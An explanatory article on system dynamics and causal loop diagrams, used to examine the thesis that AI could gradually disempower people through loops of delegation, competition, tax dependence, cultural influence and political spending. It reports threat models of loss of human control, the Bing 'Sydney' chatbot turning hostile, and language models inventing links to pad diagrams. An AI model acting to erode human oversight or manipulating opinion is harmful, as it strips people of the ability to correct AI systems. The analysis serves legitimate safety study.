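# Causal loop diagrams and system dynamics models of human disempowerment by AI

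## Feedback loops, system dynamics and the idea of gradual disempowerment

System dynamics is a method for explaining how things change over time, mainly through feedback within the system itself. Feedback occurs when a change in one quantity sets off a chain of causes and effects that alters that same quantity again. The American engineer Jay Forrester founded the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s to explain troubles in factories, and he and others later applied it to cities, epidemics and the world economy. Its most familiar product is the causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect named quantities and any closed chain of arrows is a feedback loop.

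In 2025 a group of researchers argued that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, as AI systems take over work that institutions now need people to do. They called this gradual disempowerment. Much of their argument concerns changes that reinforce one another, and researchers can use system dynamics to state such claims precisely enough to test.

### Variables, links and the two kinds of loop

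A variable in a causal loop diagram is anything that can go up or down, such as a bank balance, a temperature or the number of doctors who can read a scan unaided. An arrow between two variables is a causal link, and the sign beside it is the link's polarity. A plus means that, other things equal, the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus means that it moves in the opposite direction. Polarity doesn't indicate whether a link is good or bad, and many minus links are beneficial.

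*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) introduces the first kind of loop with the example of a bank account. A deposit of $100 at 7 percent interest earns $7 in the first year, bringing the balance to $107. The next year's interest is $7.49, bringing the balance to $114.49, and after about ten years the money has doubled.

balance →(+) interest →(+) balance

This is a reinforcing loop, which older books call positive feedback. It amplifies a change in either direction, so it can drive a decline as well as a boom. If the owner withdraws $20, next year's interest is $1.40 lower, and each year the account falls further behind what it would otherwise have held.

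A thermostat is an example of the other kind of feedback loop. When the room cools, the gap between the setting and the actual temperature widens, the heater comes on, and the room warms again.

room temperature →(−) gap below the setting →(+) heating →(+) room temperature

This loop counteracts the initial change, so it is a balancing loop. Every balancing loop has a goal, which here is the setting on the dial. In *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, published in The Systems Thinker, John Sterman advises modellers to draw the goal as a separate variable. Readers of the diagram will then ask who chose the goal and what might change it.

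If the bank pays interest continuously, the account follows dB/dt = rB, where B is the balance and r is the interest rate. The balance grows exponentially, with a doubling time of roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. An idealised thermostat follows dT/dt = k(T* − T), where T is the room temperature, T* is the setting, and k measures how strongly the heating responds. The gap between the room temperature and the setting shrinks by the same fraction in each unit of time, so the room approaches the setting ever more slowly.

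A simple count gives the sign of any loop. Each minus link flips the direction of a change that passes through it, and two flips cancel out. A loop with an even number of minus links is therefore reinforcing, and zero counts as even. A loop with an odd number is balancing. (Multiplying the signs gives the same answer: n minus links make (−1)ⁿ.) The bank account has no minus links and the thermostat has one. A run on a bank has two:

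depositors' confidence →(−) withdrawals →(−) the bank's reserves →(+) depositors' confidence

When confidence in a bank falls, withdrawals rise, withdrawals drain the reserves, and lower reserves reduce confidence further. The loop is reinforcing, even though most of its arrows are negative. Sterman calls counting the negative arrows "the fast way" to determine a loop's polarity, but prefers to trace a small change around the loop, as above, because it is easy to mislabel an arrow or miscount.

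### Stocks, flows and delays

The balance in the account and the interest that the bank pays into it are different sorts of quantity. The balance is a stock: it accumulates, and one can read it off at any moment. Interest is a flow, a rate at which a stock fills or drains, and it makes sense only per month or per year. Skill behaves like a stock in this sense, with practice filling it and forgetting draining it. The arithmetic is the same for all of them:

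stock at the next step = stock now + length of the step × (inflow − outflow)

If the yearly interest drops from $7 to $5, the balance still rises, only more slowly. A plus sign on an arrow from a flow to a stock therefore means that more of the cause leaves the effect higher than it would otherwise have been. Some authors label links "s" for same and "o" for opposite, but Sterman recommends against this because a stock can rise while the flow into it falls, as the balance does here.

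Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy (2023), in *What is System Dynamics Modeling?*, point out that every feedback loop in a working model has to contain at least one stock. Without one, a variable's value would depend on itself at the same instant, and the variable could end up with several values at once. Stocks also produce delays, because what flows in does not immediately flow out again, and a delay can make a balancing loop oscillate. Suppose the thermostat controls a heavy radiator that stays hot long after the boiler stops. The room overshoots the set temperature, then cools below it before the radiator has warmed up again, and the temperature keeps swinging even though nothing outside has changed.

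### From appliance factories to a model of the world

Forrester came across this kind of swing in industry. He had worked on feedback controls for radar antennae and gun mounts during the Second World War, and in 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school. In a 1989 speech, published as *The beginning of system dynamics*, he recalled that people from General Electric were puzzled by their household appliance plants, which sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half the staff. Forrester did not find the business cycle a convincing explanation. On a notebook page with columns for inventories, employees and orders, he used the firm's own decision rules to work out, week by week, how many people it would hire. He found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant, because the firm's ordinary hiring and inventory policies were applied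 after a delay.

That pencil-and-paper exercise became a field. Forrester's colleague Richard Bennett wrote a program that turned lists of equations into computer code, and Forrester set out the method in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) marked the book's sixtieth anniversary. Forrester's collaboration with a former mayor of Boston led to *Urban Dynamics*, which infuriated city officials, at least at first. It argued that building low-cost housing made inner-city poverty worse, because the housing took up land where jobs could have been and drew in people who needed jobs.

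In June 1970 Forrester attended a meeting in Berne of the Club of Rome, an informal circle concerned with global problems. According to Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, Forrester sketched a model of the world's economy and ecosystem on the flight home. He developed this into World2, which he published in *World Dynamics* in 1971. His former student Dennis Meadows then assembled a team to develop the work for the Club. The team produced its own version, World3, and described it for the general public in *The Limits to Growth*.

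World3 simulates five basic quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth, since more people have more children and more factories produce more of the equipment that factories need. Deaths and wear on machinery form balancing loops that counteract this growth. Hayes, who rewrote the program line by line, counted about 150 equations, of which 12 describe stocks and 21 describe flows. Nearly all the rest carry information from one part of the model to another, for example from spending on health services to life expectancy, and he found most of the complexity there. In the standard run, resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population fall steeply. Doubling the initial resources does not prevent a collapse, because the extra industry causes a pollution crisis a few decades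 later.

Despite those dates, Meadows and colleagues insisted that the model was not a forecast in the usual sense. They wanted to study what they called behaviour modes, the tendencies of a variable to grow, level off, oscillate or collapse. They compared this to throwing a ball in the air. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall back, but predicting how high it will go requires exact facts about the ball and the throw. A population that grows towards a limit can settle smoothly beneath it, overshoot and drop back once or many times, or overshoot and damage whatever supports it, as deer do when they have no predators and strip their own range. World3 tended towards overshoot and collapse, a result that economists and others attacked at once. A claim about the shape of a curve is weaker than a claim about its values in a given year, and it needs different evidence.

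### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, if imperfectly. They give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so a government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. The power that people have because institutions need their work, taxes, consent or cooperation can be called human leverage. As AI systems become more competitive substitutes for people, firms and governments come under pressure to use them, the dependence shrinks, and the deliberate controls weaken too. Because the economy, culture and states also influence one another, a loss in one can spread to the others. If this process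 ran to completion, people would no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, which the paper classes as an existential catastrophe. The argument does not require a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI that schemes to take power. It describes what could happen, and its conclusion depends on each step leading to the next.

Links of this sort are hard to check in prose. For instance, Kulveit and colleagues describe a reinforcing loop in which companies that gain from replacing workers spend some of the gain on influencing policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy and opinion let them gain still more. They also address the objection that states, markets and cultures keep one another in check through what are, in effect, balancing loops. They answer that the channels through which one system corrects another can just as easily carry harm, as when the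 tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and attitudes. A list of such mechanisms does not show which of them form loops. Anyone who draws the diagram has to decide what each arrow connects and whether its sign is positive or negative, and a reader can then look for missing balancing loops.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a related scenario, include only feedback that makes the danger worse and none that would hold it back. This goes somewhat too far as a description of the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss forces that now restrain institutions, among them elections, the threat of an uprising and the tendency of ruinous ideologies to perish with the communities that hold them, but they argue that AI would weaken these forces.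 They say much less about opposition that grows because people notice their influence shrinking, and on that point the objection seems fair.

### From a drawing to a simulation

A modeller can stop at a causal loop diagram, add rough strengths to its arrows, or build a full simulation, and each option supports a different kind of claim.

A causal loop diagram records a hypothesis about what affects what. *Long drives and red tape*, which maps rural veterans' access to primary care in the United States, cautions that "causal" here reflects what the people who made the diagram believe and does not imply formal causal inference. The signs in a diagram also do not determine what will happen. For example, births form a reinforcing loop around population and deaths form a balancing one. The population grows if there are three births and two deaths per hundred people each year, and shrinks if those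 numbers are swapped, but the diagram is the same in both cases.

Adding rough strengths partly closes that gap. In a fuzzy cognitive map, people who know the subject give each arrow a weight between −1 and 1 to show how strong the influence is. *Understanding system interdependencies in sustainable paper production from residue grass biomass* (2025) uses such weights to identify the main drivers and barriers in a regional industry. The weights are still judgements, and *Fuzzy cognitive mapping and soft models of indigenous knowledge on maternal health*, a study from Guerrero, Mexico, explicitly treats them as the opinions of those who hold the knowledge, not as a predictive statistical model.

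In a simulated model, every variable has an equation, and a computer calculates all the values one time step after another. Naugle and colleagues reserve the term "system dynamics modeling" for this kind of work. They describe its output as the logical consequences of known assumptions, which is a good reminder not to read too much into a curve. A model can need a great many assumptions. Hayes found more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values in World3, all of which had to come from knowledge of the real world.

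*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)*, a method described in a 2026 conference abstract, offers a middle option for modelers who lack such numbers. The user labels each variable in a diagram as a stock, a flow or auxiliary, or a constant. D2D then simulates interventions using only the arrows and their signs, and reports how uncertain the results are. In one comparison, its ranking of the best places to intervene was closer to the ranking from a model built from data than was a ranking based on the diagram's network structure alone. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one diagram.

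Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly in prose, but they also plot a simplified trajectory in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time, while wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Because the deadline for full automation is assumed, the plot does not show whether delegation to AI, competition and the loss of human influence would drive one another.

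## How a loop map is built and what a diagram alone cannot show

A causal loop diagram should start from a graph of the troubling quantity over time, which modellers call the reference mode. A rough sketch is enough, since it only has to show the shape that the loops must explain. Morecroft (2025), in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*, draws on fifty years of building such models and warns against mapping "the system with all its parts" without such a graph, because the modeller then has little basis for leaving anything out. This is a difficulty for the gradual disempowerment thesis because most of the decline it describes has not happened, so a map of it has to explain a curve that people fear rather than one they have recorded.

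### From a graph to a closed loop

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads scans, and its managers worry that the radiologists will forget how to read them. Their reference mode might show the share of radiologists who can read a scan unaided staying flat for years, then falling after the purchase.

The modeller next lists the variables, giving each a name that makes sense after "more" or "less". "Share of scans the AI reads" works because a share can rise and fall, but "AI" does not. In *LLM-Powered, Expert-Refined Causal Loop Diagramming via Pipeline Algebra*, Reinholtz, Eftekhari Shahroudi and Lawrence (2025) give a checklist that also calls for neutral names, such as "job stress" instead of "stressed employees". They suspect that a variable combines several things if more than about four arrows enter or leave it.

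The modeller then draws the arrows and gives each a plus or minus sign by imagining an increase in the cause, holding everything else constant, and asking which way the effect moves. If the AI reads more scans, the doctors get less unaided practice. More practice makes doctors more skilled, and more skilled doctors might be expected to hand over fewer scans.

share of scans the AI reads →(−) unaided practice →(+) unaided skill →(−) share of scans the AI reads

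The loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Starting each test with an increase prevents a common mistake. Richardson observes in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (1997) that beginners often trace a falling variable round the loop, see the next variable rise, and mark the link with a plus because of that rise, even though the two variables moved in opposite directions.

Some arrows have no single sign. In Sterman's example in The Systems Thinker, a higher price raises revenue per unit but usually reduces the number of units sold, so the map needs two paths from price to revenue. An arrow from the AI's share of scans to diagnostic errors would also need to be split into two paths, because the system may catch what a tired doctor misses and also make mistakes that nobody checks.

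Skill fades over months or years, so the modeller marks a delay on the arrow from practice to skill, usually with two short strokes. To close a chain of arrows into a loop, the modeller keeps asking what the last variable changes. Some variables, possibly including the price of the AI system, affect the loop without being affected by it, and the modeller labels them as outside drivers.

Reinholtz and colleagues also want a source stored with every arrow, whether a citation, a sentence from a document or an expert's note. For the hospital, work logs could support the arrow from AI use to practice by showing how much unaided practice the doctors get. The arrow from practice to skill needs studies of people who stopped practising. The only source for the arrow from skill back to AI use may be what doctors say about why they hand a scan over. The loop exists only if all three arrows hold, so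 we should be no more confident in it than in the arrow with the weakest source.

### Where the links come from

Modellers take causal links from published studies, statistics and people who work inside the system. Morecroft puts particular weight on those people because they know an organisation's procedures and priorities, which rarely appear in documents or databases. They are much less reliable at predicting how a set of loops will behave over time, so an interviewer learns more by asking how they make a decision than by asking what will result from it.

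In group model building, such people draw the map together. Morecroft recommends a team of three to five, including someone who owns the problem, a facilitator and an experienced modeller. A diagram can take as little as 12 hours of each person's time over three or four weeks. A simulation takes at least 20 hours of each person's time, and its builders may spend another 80 hours or more over three to six months.

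Drawing a loop map well depends largely on leaving links out. Morecroft describes a factory whose managers could in principle plan production from the stocks and orders of every firm in the supply chain. In practice they mostly watch their distributors' orders and their own inventory, so a good map has arrows from those two and few others. Similarly, if the hospital's head of radiology decides how many scans to hand over to AI by looking at costs and waiting times, and nobody measures unaided skill, the arrow from skill to AI use may not exist, and without it there is no loop.

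People have less experience to draw on when they map the larger questions about AI. Radiologists can describe how they use a scan reader today, but nobody has worked in an economy where AI does most of the jobs, so a group mapping one is pooling its members' extrapolations. The map also depends on who takes part. *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes that expert review and interviews are expensive and often miss some people's viewpoints. It proposes having language models review the diagrams before people do.

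### Diagrams drafted by language models

Language models can also draft a diagram well when a text already states the links. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) describes tests that use gibberish nouns, so that a model has to rely on the sentences instead of prior knowledge. Seven models scored between 83 and 100 percent at turning these sentences into diagrams. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation* (Liu, 2025) reports drafts close to expert quality for simple structures when the prompts were carefully chosen.

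The models did far worse on real situations, where experts had listed the mechanisms that a good diagram must contain. None passed more than one of the three tests, even though the scoring ignored unnecessary variables and arrows. They did somewhat better when they built stock-and-flow models instead of diagrams. Three tests are very few, and the models tested are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher. Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to supply the variables and suspected loops themselves, which should help, but the user still has to do the hardest thinking.

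Morecroft had raised a similar concern about the System Dynamics Bot, a program that Hosseinichimeh and colleagues described in 2024. The program found about 60 percent of the links and loops in two sets of texts. One set was passages that accompanied published diagrams and already described the loops in words. The other came from 30 students with no training in system dynamics, who wrote about the shrinking of Lake Urmia in Iran and described almost no loops. Morecroft contrasts this with Forrester's model of a growing firm, in which long delivery delays prompt the firm to order more capacity. Managers can give many reasons for investing, and it took a skilled modeller to see that this one dominated. The 60 percent figure measures how well the program transcribes links and is only weak evidence of whether it could choose the important ones.

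Without guidance, language models tend to put too much in a diagram. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) ran 53 diagram tests on a wider range of models. On tests that set an upper limit, commercial cloud models added surplus links 33 percent of the time and models running on a local computer 49 percent. When local models had to extend an existing diagram, they often dropped old links and invented new ones to close loops that the text only hinted at. Both kinds of model had trouble when a cause worked through an intermediate variable that the text never named.

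Extra loops can easily make a diagram look better than it is. In the doctoral dissertation *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra*, Reinholtz (2025) compared ChatGPT with 43 graduate students who had to find at least two loops in a chapter on groupthink by the psychologist Irving Janis. When told to answer as a high-achieving student, ChatGPT took the top three places. But having more loops raised a diagram's rank. ChatGPT's three diagrams had 8, 12 and 13 loops, while the instructor's reference diagram had 3 and came ninth, behind five of the students. If a path runs from A through B to C, adding a shortcut arrow from A to C can double the number of loops through that stretch without adding an idea. The ranking only partly corrects for such shortcuts. Reinholtz acknowledges that better measures probably exist, and holds researchers responsible for checking every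 detail of AI drafts.

An expert's objections to a single draft are more informative than the ranking. Reinholtz and colleagues asked a specialist to criticise an AI-drafted map of how new energy technology reaches the market. One variable, "macroeconomic and finance conditions", was so broad that its arrow was marked with a question mark instead of a plus or minus. "Federal and state policies" was also too vague, since stricter environmental rules discourage investment and tax incentives encourage it. The map also showed projected demand raising today's market price, but the specialist said that a projection affects people's willingness to invest. The team then added rules for variable names and arrow signs to the prompt. The new diagram looked better, but they did not formally assess it. The exercise relied on one specialist, who knew that an AI had drawn the map.

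Drafts about AI and society can also inherit gaps and errors from their source texts. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes a language model that built a fuzzy cognitive map from a Wall Street Journal article by Henry Kissinger and colleagues on the promise of AI. The paper notes that such articles usually discuss causes and effects without describing the dynamics of the underlying system. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) warns that even published articles may present a correlation as a cause, and a faithful draft will copy the mistake. A map drawn from essays on disempowerment would show what the essayists believe, and each arrow would still need its own evidence.

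### Richardson's objection to the signs

Even causal loop diagrams that people draft carefully share a flaw that comes from the notation. People usually read a plus sign to mean that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, but this reading fails whenever the cause is a flow and the effect is the stock it feeds. Richardson first described the problem in a 1976 paper, which the *System Dynamics Review* reprinted in 1986, and returned to it in 1997 because diagrams with "s" and "o" labels had become popular.

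Births and population make the point. Take a town of 1,000 people where, for now, nobody dies or moves.

| Year | Births | Population at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,120 |

The population rises every year while births fall, even though the plus sign on the arrow from births to population is usually read to mean that the two move in the same direction. With 20 deaths a year included, the population still rises, to 1,030, 1,050 and then 1,060. In symbols, dP/dt = b − d, where P is the population, b is births per year and d is deaths per year. The population grows as long as b exceeds d, whether b is rising or falling.

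One fix is to read the plus as "higher than it would otherwise have been". If births had stayed at 50 in the town without deaths, the population would have reached 1,150, so the fall in births did leave it lower. Richardson accepts that this definition works but objects that it hides the real issue, that births are a flow and population is a stock. He prefers to let a plus mean either that A adds to B or that a change in A moves B in the same direction, and to draw boxes around the obvious stocks. Every loop in a complete model contains a stock, so every loop has at least one arrow that a reader can misinterpret.

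With AI, the mistake could lead to bad policy. If people slowed the handover of tasks to AI, the share of tasks that AI does would still rise, only more slowly, until people took tasks back faster than they handed them over. But a reader who sees a plus arrow from "tasks newly handed to AI each year" to "share of tasks that AI does" might conclude that slowing the handover would give some of the work back to people.

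### One diagram, two behaviours

Correct signs still don't say how strong each link is. *Thinking in Systems*, a textbook by Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, considers a heated room that leaks warmth to the cold outdoors. One balancing loop pulls the temperature towards the thermostat setting and another pulls it towards the temperature outside. Adding the leak to the thermostat equation gives

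dT/dt = k(T* − T) − c(T − T₀)

where T₀ is the outdoor temperature, c is the rate of leakage and k is still the strength of the heating. The room settles at (kT* + cT₀)/(k + c). Let the setting be 20 °C and the outdoor temperature 0 °C. With k = 0.9 and c = 0.1 per hour, the room ends up at a comfortable 18 °C. With a weak furnace and poor insulation, say k = 0.1 and c = 0.3, it ends up at 5 °C. The diagram is the same for both rooms.

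Two systems with the same diagram can produce differently shaped curves over time. In Morecroft's example, Juliet warms to Romeo when he loves her, but Romeo cools when she loves him.

Romeo's love →(+) Juliet's love →(−) Romeo's love

This is a balancing loop, with one minus sign. If Juliet's love, J, always equals Romeo's, R, and Romeo's changes at the rate dR/dt = −bJ, where b measures how strongly he recoils, then his love fades towards zero. Morecroft instead makes both loves stocks, so that Juliet's builds up gradually, at the rate dJ/dt = aR, where a is her responsiveness. Their loves then rise and fall in a cycle that never settles. When Juliet's love peaks, Romeo's has already dropped to zero and is still falling, so hers soon falls too. Each cycle lasts 2π/√(ab). With a and b both at 0.4 per month, that is 15.7 months, which fits Morecroft's simulation, where the pair return to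 their starting point just before month 16.

A system with a single stock cannot cycle like this. Morecroft quotes a 1975 explanation by Mass and Senge, who consider rabbits in a closed field. The rabbits multiply until crowding makes deaths equal births, and then the population stops changing. Because births and deaths depend only on the population, they stop changing too, and nothing pushes the population past that level.

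The same ambiguity affects any map in which people who lose influence resist and so slow delegation to AI. The arrows form a balancing loop, but they don't show whether delegation would level off, swing back and forth, or grow very large because resistance takes decades to build.

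## The loops that join delegation, competition and human leverage

Two variables recur when the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is redrawn as loops. Delegation is the share of tasks and decisions that people hand to AI. Limits on delegation are whatever keeps a person in a role that an AI could fill, such as a law that requires a human judge, a union contract, or customers who refuse to deal with a machine.

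The paper argues directly for some of the arrows and supports others only with an example or a historical parallel. A few are reconstructions that the paper at most implies, but they are needed to close a chain into a loop.

### Competition between firms and between states

Suppose an insurer lets an AI system settle claims and uses the savings to lower premiums. Customers switch to that insurer, and its rivals have to cut costs or lose more business.

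delegation →(+) pressure on those who have not delegated →(+) delegation

The loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Kulveit and colleagues argue for both arrows. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, partly because a firm can copy an AI system at will while a skilled person takes years to train. Employing people also brings taxes and regulations that mostly don't apply to AI. They make the same argument about states, which risk falling behind in weapons, economic planning and diplomacy.

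This pressure could begin before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business even though their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while a person still approves it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a second loop, in which everyone needs more AI to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace of business.

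delegation →(+) pace of business →(+) delegation

Both arguments are plausible, but a rise in delegation would not confirm either, since AI is getting better and cheaper and firms would delegate more for that reason alone.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why competing firms automate too much. The model has N identical firms whose workers are also their customers. Automating a task saves a firm s, but the displaced worker spends ℓ less on the industry's products, and all N firms share that loss equally. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. A firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas firms that maximised their joint profit would stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

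Suppose the wage is 100 per task and AI costs 30, so s is 70, and suppose ℓ is 35 and k is 100. A monopolist automates 35 percent of its tasks, each of two competitors automates 52.5 percent, and each firm in a very crowded market automates almost 70 percent. The competing firms all earn less than they would if they had all automated less. The excess automation disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income, because ℓ is then zero.

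This supports the claim that competition increases delegation, but through a different mechanism from the first loop. In the basic model, a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so no arrow runs from their delegation to its own. In an extended version, AI also raises output, which gives each firm the added incentive of taking customers from its rivals, though these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

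### Workers' bargaining power

While the insurer needs its claims staff, they can threaten to strike, and their union may win a contract clause that requires a person to work on every disputed claim. Once AI can settle most claims, the threat loses its force, the insurer drops the clause at the next negotiation, and more claims go to AI.

delegation →(−) need for human work →(+) workers' bargaining power →(+) limits on delegation →(−) delegation

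This loop is also reinforcing because it has two minus signs. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first two arrows. They expect unions to lose leverage when employers have an AI alternative, and consumers to lose influence as their income from work shrinks. The third arrow is a reconstruction, because they do not trace how weaker unions would lead to looser limits. They do argue for the last arrow, proposing rules that require human oversight to hold back AI's influence, though they expect firms to have strong reasons to evade them.

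The argument depends mainly on the first arrow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. An executive's explanation is weak evidence of why layoffs happened, and cuts at one company do not show that the economy needs fewer people. Automation has also created new tasks for people in the past, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI, unlike earlier machines, may be able to do the new tasks too.

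This loop is also in tension with their claim that AI currently operates in a regulatory vacuum. If they are right, the loop has few formal limits to remove. Much of what holds delegation back would then be the tasks AI still does badly or expensively. The loop should matter more in medicine, law and government, where rules and professional licences already reserve many decisions for people.

They explicitly describe another economic loop as self-reinforcing, and it can start before AI can do the job. A student who expects AI to draft contracts may decide against law school, and a law firm with the same expectation may stop hiring trainees. A few years later, there are fewer lawyers who could do the work.

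expected delegation →(−) investment in human skills →(+) human skills →(−) delegation →(+) expected delegation

People may also lose skills they already have if they stop using them. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a loop in which this happens, and acknowledges that there is some evidence for the separate links but that no long-term study has tested the whole loop.

### The state and its sources of revenue

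Governments have long needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more responsive, and they say it helped South Korea and Taiwan move from autocracy to democracy. Their co-author David Duvenaud told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. If taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, governments will need their people less.

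delegation →(−) share of revenue from wages →(+) government's incentive to answer to citizens →(+) limits on delegation →(−) delegation

Automating the police and the army would also weaken this incentive, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first arrow and illustrate the second with rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxes. The third arrow is a reconstruction, since a government that answers to its citizens will limit delegation only if they want it to.

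*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small chunks of text that models process), also draws the comparison with rentier states, but says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their citizens are fairly well off and have little say in government, which fits the disempowerment thesis better than poverty would. Norway is a harder case for the thesis, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rentier states show that a government with its own income can avoid sharing power, but they are much weaker evidence that an established democracy would take power back from its citizens.

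The loop also assumes that the government can tax AI profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company runs the AI, charges a tax-deductible licence fee and books the profit abroad. Corporate tax captures almost none of that profit, and a robot tax falls on physical automation, which earns much less. A levy on digital revenue works better. Without one, such a country could lose wage taxes and gain little, leaving its government poorer but still reliant on workers.

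*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a more hopeful loop:

economic growth from AI →(+) tax revenue →(+) public goods →(+) economic growth

Both loops can operate at once, because this one concerns how much money the government collects and the other concerns who the money comes from. For example, a government could build better roads while having less reason to listen to the people who use them.

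### Culture and the ability to organise

To limit delegation, people have to notice that something is wrong and then act together. AI could make both harder as it takes over more of the writing, recommending and discussing of ideas.

delegation in media and conversation →(+) AI's influence on opinion →(−) people's ability to organise →(+) limits on delegation →(−) delegation

Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first two arrows. AI can test persuasive messages far faster than people can learn to resist them, and they note that societies adapted slowly to spam and online radicalisation. They also expect states to use AI to shape opinion, which would make organised resistance harder.

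Kulveit and colleagues' most concrete example is a smaller loop, in which AI output becomes training data for later AI. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began showing a volatile, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. They say that the harm was small. The episode shows how a pattern of behaviour can spread through AI systems, but it is not evidence about whether AI stops people from organising.

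In *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), the whole process starts with culture. Harmful culture leads to harmful politics, then to bad regulation and faster adoption of AI, which changes culture further. Sahoo calls the process self-concealing because culture shapes what people want, so those whose values have shifted see nothing to resist. As evidence that this already happens, Sahoo says that recommendation algorithms have swayed elections and eroded trust in institutions, but cites only a 2014 book chapter.

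Self-concealment is hard to test, because people who accept AI quietly may be captured or simply content. Open hostility is easier to interpret. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a backlash from both American parties against the AI industry's election spending. People who react like that have evidently noticed something they dislike, so the process cannot be very far along in the United States.

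The minus sign in this loop is also doubtful. AI can help people find allies, understand a bill or draft a petition, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. A careful diagram would need separate paths for help with organising and for manipulation, and nobody knows yet which is stronger.

### Money and political influence

The last loop passes from the economy into politics and back.

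delegation →(+) wealth of AI companies →(+) political spending →(−) limits on delegation →(−) delegation

Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first two arrows and illustrate the third with the tobacco industry. The 2026 midterm elections in the United States provide newer evidence. Much of the AI companies' money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that industry-backed groups were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

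Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First, the two main networks of AI super PACs. Together they spent $50.7 million. Of this, $21.3 million went towards supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost. But most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election also lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

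The arrow from wealth to spending is therefore well supported, but the arrow from spending to looser limits is uncertain. Bores's defeat may discourage other legislators from writing similar bills, but he said the money had raised the profile of the issue. Companies also have ways to gain influence outside elections, such as lobbying whoever wins.

### When a loop uses up the means of correcting it

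Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, explain why people might not step in even if things got very bad. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat reduces people's capacity to respond to that same threat.

threat →(−) capacity to respond →(−) threat

In one of their examples, a criminal gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes the gang harder to prosecute and lets it grow. They distinguish the capacity to understand a problem from the capacity to act on it and, for groups, to coordinate. In the loops above, cultural influence would mostly reduce understanding and coordination, while the loss of jobs and tax leverage would reduce people's power to act even if they understood the problem. The point of no return comes when containing the threat takes more capacity than people have left, which happens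 before they have lost all of it.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt say they have no tight argument that most existential risks work this way. Their examples include HIV, cults and dying companies, all chosen because the response failed. A fair test would also count threats that provoked a stronger response, as many infections do.

The working paper *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* (Humayoon, 2025) applies a similar idea to national economies. Jaffar Humayoon's summary of it appears on Futurium, a European Commission website where members of the public can post, and does not represent the Commission's views.

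Humayoon lists nine loops, although he describes one of them as a state of the whole system. He mainly argues that each loop uses up a resource that people would need to correct the others. As wages fall, households borrow to get by, and when they default, banks cut back on credit. Revenue from wage taxes falls too, so governments lose doctors, teachers and officials, public services get worse, and people lose trust in reform. A government that then wanted to replace the lost wages would lack the money and perhaps also the staff. Humayoon calls this the redistribution paradox and recommends building a fund while revenue is still healthy.

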